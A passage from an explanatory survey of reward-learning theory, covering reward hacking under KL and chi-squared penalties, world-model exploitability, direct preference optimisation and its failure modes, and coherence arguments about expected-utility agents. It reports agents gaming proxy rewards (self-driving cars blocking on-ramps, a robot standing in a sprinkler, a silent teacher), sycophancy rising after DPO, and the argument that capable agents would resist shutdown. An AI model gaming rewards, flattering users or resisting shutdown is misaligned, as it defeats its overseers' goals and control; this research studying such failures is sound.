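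Heavy tails may become more common as AI systems start to pursue results in the outside world. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent that exploits a bug in a physics simulation can reach values thousands of times higher than normal. The post suggests keeping the reward within fixed limits, or capping how much more likely any action can become. Such limits are a drawback when the extreme values are real, because a trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

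### Staying close to an imitation of people

The starting model in RLHF has learned to predict what people write, so it only approximates them. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed that a small KL divergence from such a model does not guarantee a small divergence from people. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, and the model presses it one time in a thousand. A policy identical to the model has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite divergence from the person, because the person's probability of pressing the button is zero.

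Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In one of these explanations, people behave normally until something unprecedented happens, and then start maximising the proxy reward. This explanation fits all the data as well as the normal one does, so no amount of past data can rule it out. The imitator can only give it less weight, depending on how much longer its program is.

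If the program needs 20 extra bits, for example, the weight falls by a factor of about a million (2²⁰). A policy that switches to maximising the reward after the event then has a KL divergence of at most about 20 × ln 2 ≈ 14, no matter how long it continues. To exclude this policy, a developer would need a stricter limit than that. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extremely slowly.

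An experiment tested part of the argument by training Mixtral, a language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral also played the student, and the teacher's reward depended on how positive the student's replies were. The teacher had a total KL budget for each conversation. With a budget of 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, and short turns left room for more turns. With a budget of 10, the teacher was silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 compared the conversations and preferred the original model to the 20-budget teacher 88.7% of the time.

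Most of the divergence from the original model came at the start of a conversation, when the teacher switched to silence. After that, the original model gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added little divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to look at the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token. The experiment supports the idea that a trained model can exploit simple behaviour while diverging little from the original model. It does not test the claim that the best way to get reward is usually simple, and the ideal imitator in the theorem cannot be built.

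Cohen and colleagues also propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If the set includes an accurate model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so limiting the KL divergence from the imitator also limits the divergence from the person. The probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that no state-of-the-art language model was trained in a way that reflected the idea.

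### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared penalty

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) responded to the hackability theorem by changing the definition of reward hacking. They argued that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under familiar behaviour. A traffic planner might reward a high average speed because traffic usually flows well when cars are moving fast. Their definition therefore starts from a base policy that represents familiar behaviour, and requires only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, r, in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy gets.

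This definition allows a useful guarantee. For any policy that stays within situations that the base policy sometimes encounters, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is the increase in average reward over the base policy, divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence, χ², which measures how far the new policy's distribution of states and actions, μ, has moved from the base policy's, μ₀. It equals the average of μ/μ₀ − 1 under the new policy.

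Suppose that the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is 1.25 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.25, which no longer guarantees an improvement. Developers can therefore maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ², and the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

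The chi-squared divergence increases much faster than the KL divergence when a policy does something that used to be very rare. In the earlier table's row for M = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is 0.035 and χ² is about a trillion. The square root of χ² is therefore about a million, while the gain is 1,000. If the proxy's standard deviation is around 1, the penalty easily outweighs the gain unless the correlation is almost perfect.

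Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare the situations that two policies reach. The usual penalty compares the actions that the policies would take in the same situation, but small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The new penalty would detect this. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the two comparisons are equivalent.

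They tested the penalties in five environments:

- **Traffic:** a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short journeys. Without a penalty, the cars blocked the on-ramps so that the motorway stayed clear.
- **Pandemic:** a policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose:** a policy gives insulin, and the proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health.
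- **RLHF:** a small reward model is the proxy for a larger one.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a small grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the plants appear to be watered.

The table gives the true reward in each environment, where higher is better. For the penalties on situations, it shows the better of two versions, one based on states alone and one based on both states and actions.

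| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | KL on situations | χ² on situations | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 | not tested |
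| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was harmful in every setting. In the glucose simulation, most of the benefit came from having the penalty compare situations instead of actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. In the pandemic simulation, KL did better than chi-squared, and every method did far worse than training on the true reward. In RLHF, the difference between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the variation between runs of the KL method. These results also use the best penalty strength for each method, and developers could not choose it this way without knowing the true reward.

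### Imperfect models of the world

An AI system can also have the right reward but mispredict what its actions will do. Many systems plan with a world model, which predicts how their surroundings will change. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies hackability to such models. Two world models are exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another under the first model and a lower return under the second.

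For example, if the delivery robot believes that boxes block the ramp 80% of the time, when they block it half the time, it takes the stairs even though its reward function is perfect.

The paper proves that on any set of policies containing an open set, two world models are exploitable unless they rank every policy alike or one of them gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues' argument does not carry over directly, because the return is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of moving between states. The new proof uses small changes to a policy. If some small change increases the return under one model and reduces it under the other, the models are exploitable. If no such change exists anywhere, the proof shows that the models must rank all policies in the same order. The result for rewards follows as a special case.

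Finite sets of policies offer less protection here. The paper describes one on which every pair of world models is exploitable, apart from the same uninteresting exceptions. (It also adds a missing condition to Skalse and colleagues' theorem about finite sets.)

A weaker requirement is easier to meet. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that developers only mind if each model prefers a different policy by more than ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions of the next state, measured as a difference in probability. The paper proves that no such disagreement is possible if the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

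H = ½ × (1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ))

With a tolerance of ε = 1 and a model error of δ = 0.01, H is 11, so a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a horizon of 10, is safe. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100. The model's error must then be about 0.0001 or less to meet the same tolerance, so planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

### Whether training changed

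The clearest influence of these theorems is on other research. Laidlaw and colleagues responded to the result that only an equivalent proxy is unhackable by calling the definition behind it "clearly too restrictive" and replacing it with one that permits a guarantee. Kwa and colleagues concluded from their own results that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

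There is much less evidence that the theorems changed how companies train the models they release. Researchers were already using the KL penalty to train language models by 2019, three years before the hackability theorem, and Laidlaw and colleagues present their bound partly as an explanation of why an existing practice works. They still described the KL penalty as the industry standard when they proposed replacing it.

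Observed reward hacking is a more plausible reason than a theorem for developers to take precautions. The boat race dates from 2016, and Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues also noted in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care, so companies had little reason to abandon learned rewards because of a worst-case theorem.

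It is also unclear how much the KL penalty restrains newer models. In the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one writer guessed that it mainly keeps individual sentences natural and has little effect on a model's long-term plans. If so, a model could write fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking. This is only an intuition, but it fits the example of the silent teacher, whose behaviour became very unlike a person's although its KL divergence was limited.

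## Training language models directly on human comparisons

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, because the language model has to keep generating new replies for the reward model to score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization*, with a few lines of algebra, that developers can skip both the reinforcement learning and the separate reward model. Their derivation ends with a training objective that developers have used on some of the best-known open models.

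### The derivation

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y, and r(y) the reward for that reply. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀. The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Each reply's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is the best one because the RLHF objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it falls to its minimum, zero, when π equals π*.

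Researchers already knew this formula, but it was hard to use, because computing Z means summing over every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

The next step needs an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, says that the probability of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

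P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1.1 gives 75%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Both replies answer the same prompt, so β ln Z appears in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The probability of each human choice then depends only on the policy and the starting model. Developers can adjust the policy to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which means minimising the average of

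loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π₀(l)))

where w is the reply the rater preferred, l is the one they rejected, and σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that writing the reward this way loses no generality. Any reward function can be put in the required form by adding, for each prompt, a constant to the rewards of all replies, which changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. This ambiguity in the reward is therefore harmless, unlike those that arise in inferring goals from behaviour.

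### One comparison in numbers

Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel, and the model has only two possible replies. Reply A gives the courier's phone number, and reply B is a long apology. Their starting probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. Three out of four raters prefer A, and β is 1.

In standard RLHF, the reward model learns that A is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more than B. Setting B's reward to zero gives Z = 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so the best policy gives A with probability 1.2/1.8 ≈ 0.667. DPO reaches the same policy without computing a reward or Z:

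| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| Probability of B | 0.600 | 0.333 |
| Predicted share of raters who prefer A | 50% | 75% |
| Loss when a rater chose A | 0.693 | 0.288 |
| Loss when a rater chose B | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Average loss | 0.693 | 0.562 |

Any other split between A and B has a higher average loss. A smaller β lets training change the model more. Here training triples the odds of A against B, but with β = 0.1 it would multiply them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

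### Who used it

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It did at least as well as PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, at summarising, conversing and controlling the sentiment of text. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, developers did not find the right data and settings until about autumn 2023. Two open models released that autumn, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then prompted much similar work.

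*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta chose DPO over PPO because DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta still trained a reward model, which it used to select good replies for an earlier stage of training. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared several algorithms and found that only a version of DPO that adjusts for reply length improved on the starting model overall. Training the 70-billion-parameter model this way took 19 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 chips.

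These reports are fairly strong evidence that a derivation changed what people built, since the developers cite it and run its final formula. But the developers say they prefer the resulting method because of its cost and test results.

By 2025, DPO was often a middle stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model that first learns to imitate good replies, then goes through DPO, and finally gets reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Lecture 5*, from the same course as Lambert's lecture, gives the example of adding all the primes below 20, with a reward of 1 for the answer 77. Such a reward needs no model of human choice, but it cannot score an explanation of opportunity cost. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO improved the model's reasoning beyond what imitation alone achieved and prepared it for the last stage.

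The comparisons in these newer pipelines often involve no human raters. Half of Olmo 3's pairs treat a reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO and remained high after the final training stage. Training only on the large-versus-small pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

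Developers were still using DPO in 2026. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks. Plain DPO made this model less accurate, and DPO helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly between the subnetworks. Lambert lists recent models from NVIDIA and Liquid AI that use variants of DPO. He thinks developers can get a solid model with DPO, but that getting the best one requires other methods, which most laboratories can afford.

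### When raters always agree

The derivation guarantees that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model fits the comparisons perfectly. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, examined what happens when raters are nearly unanimous. In the parcel example, 75% agreement multiplies the odds of reply A by 3, 99% agreement by 99, and 99.9% agreement by 999. If every rater prefers A, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy never gives reply B, however large the KL penalty's coefficient β is.

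Unanimity is common in real datasets because developers collect few judgements of each pair. A single judgement is always unanimous, and three raters who would each choose A 80% of the time will all choose A about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

In principle, standard RLHF has the same flaw. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it suffers less in practice because developers restrain the reward model during training, so it never learns infinite rewards. DPO dropped the separate reward model and lost this accidental protection. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the model a finite target. IPO minimises (gap − 1/(2β))², where the gap is the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss. With β = 1 and unanimous raters, it therefore multiplies the odds of A by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 and no further. The paper proves that this objective has a single optimum and shows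 that IPO outperforms DPO on small artificial problems.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes a related weakness in DPO, which can wrongly assign high rewards to replies missing from the data. Avoiding this requires a β so large that the model learns too little. The paper replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which works with a smaller β.

### When the preferred reply becomes less likely

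DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies, so it can fall while the preferred reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected reply's log-probability drops more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other replies, which may be much worse.

The mechanism depends on how a language model scores words. It stores a list of numbers, a vector, for each word and computes another vector from the text so far. The better a word's vector lines up with the text's vector, the more likely the word is. Suppose one number in each word's vector records how positive the word is: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". A developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The easiest way to widen the gap is to increase the matching number in the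 text's vector, because "No" is less negative than "Never". If that number rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the probabilities become:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.46 |

With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, yet the model is now over four times as likely to say the opposite of what the developer wanted.

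Razin and colleagues proved a general version, assuming very small training steps and treating the text's vectors as freely adjustable. For one-word replies, the preferred word tends to lose more probability when its vector resembles the rejected word's, and when the vectors of other likely words align with the difference between those two vectors. The words whose vectors align most with that difference gain the most probability. In experiments on a single prompt, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and forms of "Yes" were among the words that gained most.

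For longer replies, the theory led to a measure of similarity called the CHES score. The score is S₊·S₋ − S₊·S₊, where S₊ and S₋ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected replies. Higher values mean more similar replies. Razin and colleagues trained three models on 512-pair groups with different scores. Preferred replies lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two replies did not predict these changes.

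The most worrying experiment used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. Both models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both replies were refusals. In those pairs, another model picked the better refusal. Training lowered Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on requests left out of training. As with "No" and "Never", training the models to prefer one refusal to another made compliance more likely.

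Razin and colleagues then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and the refusal rate rose instead. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that refusals fell again. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred reply also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Meta had already added a term against falling probabilities to Llama 3's training, citing earlier work, so this theory cannot have been its reason. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there.

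### Networks and preferences that do not fit

The derivation also assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities over replies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proved that when this assumption fails, DPO can make a model worse even with unlimited, accurate data.

In a version of their example, replies A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the replies probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO with β = 1 raises θ to about 1, because that value correctly predicts how often raters prefer A to C. The probabilities become 67%, 9% and 24%, so the best reply, B, is now much less likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.85. Standard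 RLHF with an accurate reward model would instead lower θ, since B has a higher reward than A.

Gopalan and colleagues expect the problem to be typical because real networks have billions of parameters but vastly more possible replies. Their method, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss so that the rewards can fit the comparisons without pushing the model in the wrong direction. In their tests on language models, it consistently matched human preferences better than DPO.

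A larger network cannot help if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 75% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, and 75% prefer B to reply C. Under the model, the reward of A must exceed that of C by about 2.2, so 90% must prefer A to C. If only 75% do, no reward function fits all three results, even though the majority ranking is A, B, C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this misfit by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of replies, squaring the total and averaging. The result, called triangle-curl, is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

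DPO's excess loss is provably at most the sum of two terms, one for the network's limited capacity and one for triangle-curl. A larger network can make the first term arbitrarily small but does not change the second. If the log-odds and rewards stay within fixed bounds, the excess loss is also at least a constant times triangle-curl, so some error remains whenever the preferences do not fit a single reward function.

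### Raters who want different things

Pooling comparisons from raters with different tastes can easily violate the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained on such comparisons ranks replies by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers a reply to the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a reward model that can represent any function. Because DPO fits the same model of choice, its implied rewards follow the same ranking under these assumptions.

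Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write an angry letter to a landlord. It can write the angry letter, write a milder one or refuse, and there are three groups of raters:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Angry letter | Milder letter | Refusal |
| 20% | Angry letter | Refusal | Milder letter |
| 45% | Milder letter | Refusal | Angry letter |

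The angry letter is the first choice of 55% of raters and beats each alternative by 55% to 45%, so its Borda count is 0.55. The milder letter loses to the angry one but beats refusal by 80% to 20%, so its Borda count is (0.45 + 0.80)/2 = 0.625. Refusal gets 0.325. The reward model therefore ranks the milder letter first, although most raters prefer the angry one.

The fitted rewards are about 0.21 for the milder letter, 0 for the angry one and −0.63 for refusal. They predict that 55% of raters prefer the milder letter to the angry one, but 55% actually prefer the angry one. This happens because the fit matches each reply's total share of wins, and the milder letter's many wins against refusal raise its total. If developers had left refusals out of the comparisons, the angry letter would have come first.

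Raters can also gain by lying. If the first group claimed to prefer refusal to the milder letter, the milder letter's Borda count would drop to 0.45 and the angry letter would win. Economists and political theorists have long known that Borda voting rewards this kind of dishonesty.

Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which benefits the majority slightly but deprives low-income students of information they badly need. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Standard training does rank replies by average benefit if the differences between raters are noise that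 is independent and similarly distributed for every reply.

In response, Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that raters disagree or judged replies by different standards. Developers can then rank replies by a score near the bottom of the range, which penalizes replies that some raters would strongly object to.

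They tested this on a dataset in which people had picked the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. They also collected pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
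|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, ranked by average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did worse than the standard one when it ranked replies by their average scores, so the improvement came from using the low end of the range. Siththaranjan and colleagues got these figures by scoring existing replies and did not train a chatbot on the new rewards.

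## Whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

People's choices don't always fit a single reward function. Many alignment researchers have argued that the choices of a capable AI agent must fit one, because an agent without consistent values would keep losing things it cares about. They usually add that such an agent would gather resources and resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT), in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets out the core of the argument in three steps:

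1. If no utility function can represent an agent's preferences, the agent will in some situations follow a dominated strategy. Such a strategy is worse than an available alternative in some way that the agent cares about, and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents do not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI agents act as expected-utility maximisers.

Thornley traces the first premise to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro and quotes many later versions, including several by Eliezer Yudkowsky. These writers often cite "coherence theorems" in support, but Thornley argues that no theorem establishes the premise.

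### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem in this debate. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are options with a known probability for each outcome. The agent's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

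| Axiom | Requirement | Preferences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Someone cannot compare an apple with an orange, and a small bonus on either side does not help |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Someone cannot taste one extra lump of sugar in coffee, so is indifferent between one and two lumps and between two and three, but prefers three to one |
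| Independence | If X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is the same | Someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse | Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however small, for the second bar |

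The independence example shows why a broken axiom rules out a utility function. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1M) > ½ × u($3M). The second requires ⅓ × u($3M) > ⅔ × u($1M), which simplifies to ½ × u($3M) > u($1M) and contradicts the first.

The theorem therefore identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent. It does not show that an agent with other preferences would lose anything by having them.

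### How a money pump works

Money-pump arguments are meant to show that a capable agent would maximise expected utility. In an example from Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean has three contracts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) and assistant professor at $6,000 (C). A candidate prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because it pays much more. The candidate holds A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, then $20 to swap C for B, then $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the same preferences would lead to the same trades again.

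A candidate who knew about all three offers in advance would avoid paying by stopping at C, because taking B would lead to buying back A, and they prefer C to A. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to go away. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B in exchange for A. If they refuse that too, the dean offers C in exchange for A.

The candidate reasons backwards. They prefer C to A, so they would accept the last offer. Refusing B would therefore leave them with C, so they would accept B. Refusing to pay would therefore leave them with B, so they pay the $20 if they prefer A to B by more than that. They have then paid for a contract they already held, even though they foresaw every offer.

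Even this version needs premises that are not theorems. One is that a rational agent never knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. Another is that preferences are irrational if they lead to such a payment in any possible situation, however unlikely. A third, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is that the agent should compare only the options still open to it and ignore those it has passed up. Much of the dispute depends on this third premise.

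### The case against completeness

Thornley examined the results that other writers had called coherence theorems and found that none proves the first premise. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not concern exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, but they apply to beliefs. They show that an agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. The complete class theorem comes closest. It proves that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possibility a nonzero probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

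An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if a dollar is added to it. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn if a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls the second case a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as the egg and also the same utility as the egg plus a dollar.

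Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A-minus, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between A and B, or between A-minus and B. It starts with A. A trader offers B for A, and the agent may accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has A-minus, although it could have kept A.

The agent does not have to make both trades. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg when it took the album, so under this rule it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

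The rule never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and reasons backwards. Suppose the agent has given up A and now has to choose between X and Y. The rule could make it act against a strict preference only by excluding X for being worse than A when Y is even worse than X. But then both X and Y would be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A.

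Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms rely on completeness. This is true of the arguments for the full axioms, but Gustafsson also gives money pumps that work without completeness against weaker violations, including cycles like the job candidate's. An agent with preferential gaps therefore still has a reason to avoid cycles.

### Whether the escape rule works

Yudkowsky replied under Thornley's post that he could supply the missing step by swapping any two goods the agent could not compare, in whichever direction helped the pump. An agent with no preference would presumably not object. This works against an agent that accepts every trade it does not dislike, but an agent following Thornley's rule refuses the trade that would complete the pump.

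Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that was incoherent but not dominated. He compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Another commenter suggested an agent that follows the rule and ranks one bundle of apples and bananas above another only if the first has at least as many of each. Such an agent wants fruit, and under Thornley's assumptions no trader can exploit the gaps in its preferences.

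Part of the disagreement was about what the term "coherence theorem" means. One commenter compared denying that coherence theorems exist to denying that voting theorems exist on the grounds that Arrow's assumptions do not always hold. Thornley replied that people could define the term more loosely, but that the first premise would still lack a proof.

Gustafsson's book contains a stronger reply. Once the agent has swapped the egg for the album, giving up the egg is a sunk cost and no reason to refuse A-minus. An agent that ignores sunk costs could still protect itself by refusing the first trade, but Gustafsson constructed a money pump that works even against this cautious agent. The agent starts with the egg and receives up to four offers, and the game ends when it accepts one. The table is easiest to follow from the bottom row upwards.

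| Offer in exchange for the egg | Where refusing could lead | What a cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The egg minus $1 | The egg minus $2, or the album | Accepts, because refusing could lead to something worse and to nothing better |
| 2. The egg minus $2 | The album | Could go either way |
| 3. The album | The album minus $1, or the egg | Accepts, for the same reason as in the first row |
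| 4. The album minus $1 | The egg | Could go either way |

The agent pays a dollar for an egg that it could have kept by refusing all four offers. Thornley's rule also blocks this pump. An agent that has refused the egg minus $1 will not take the egg minus $2, and one that has refused the album will not take the album minus $1. The agent can therefore refuse every offer and be sure of keeping the egg.

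Gustafsson would call it a mistake to let past offers matter in this way. He grants that his argument for completeness would be blocked if agents were required to stick to a plan unless they prefer to deviate, but he sees nothing irrational in dropping a plan once the reason for adopting it has gone. This disagreement matters more for philosophy than for AI. Gustafsson wants to show that rational agents ought to have complete preferences, whereas the alignment argument depends on advanced AI systems actually having them. A system that keeps track of its past choices avoids the loss whether or not its reasons for doing so are good.

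Another objection is that following the rule amounts to completing the agent's preferences. After giving up the egg, the agent always chooses the album over A-minus, as if it preferred the album. Thornley accepted that this is a preference if preferring something only means reliably choosing it. He suggested a stricter definition, under which the agent must also take opportunities to make the preferred outcome more likely. He also thought it important that the agent closes a gap in its preferences only when a particular series of offers requires it, because some designs for AI systems that accept shutdown rely on such gaps.

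### Whether agents would complete their own preferences

In 2019, John Wentworth argued that agents with incomplete preferences need not be exploitable. He compared them to a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) retracts this. Nate Soares had persuaded Wentworth that such a committee misses gains, and that it has an incentive to capture them by completing its preferences.

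In their example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. John values anchovy at 1, mushroom at 2 and pepperoni at 3. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni.

Suppose they share 100 pizzas and are offered at most one switch for each. On 10 occasions they have mushroom and could switch to anchovy, and on 20 they have anchovy and could switch to pepperoni. Before they start, John agrees to give up his veto, and David agrees to toss a coin once to decide whether to give up his. The 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy, and on average 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. On average, the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and each friend gains 10 points.

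Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar bargain is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot compare a third with either. They offer the argument as an intuitive sketch and list its weak points. For example, the friends plan ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade, and they have to agree about which offers are likely.

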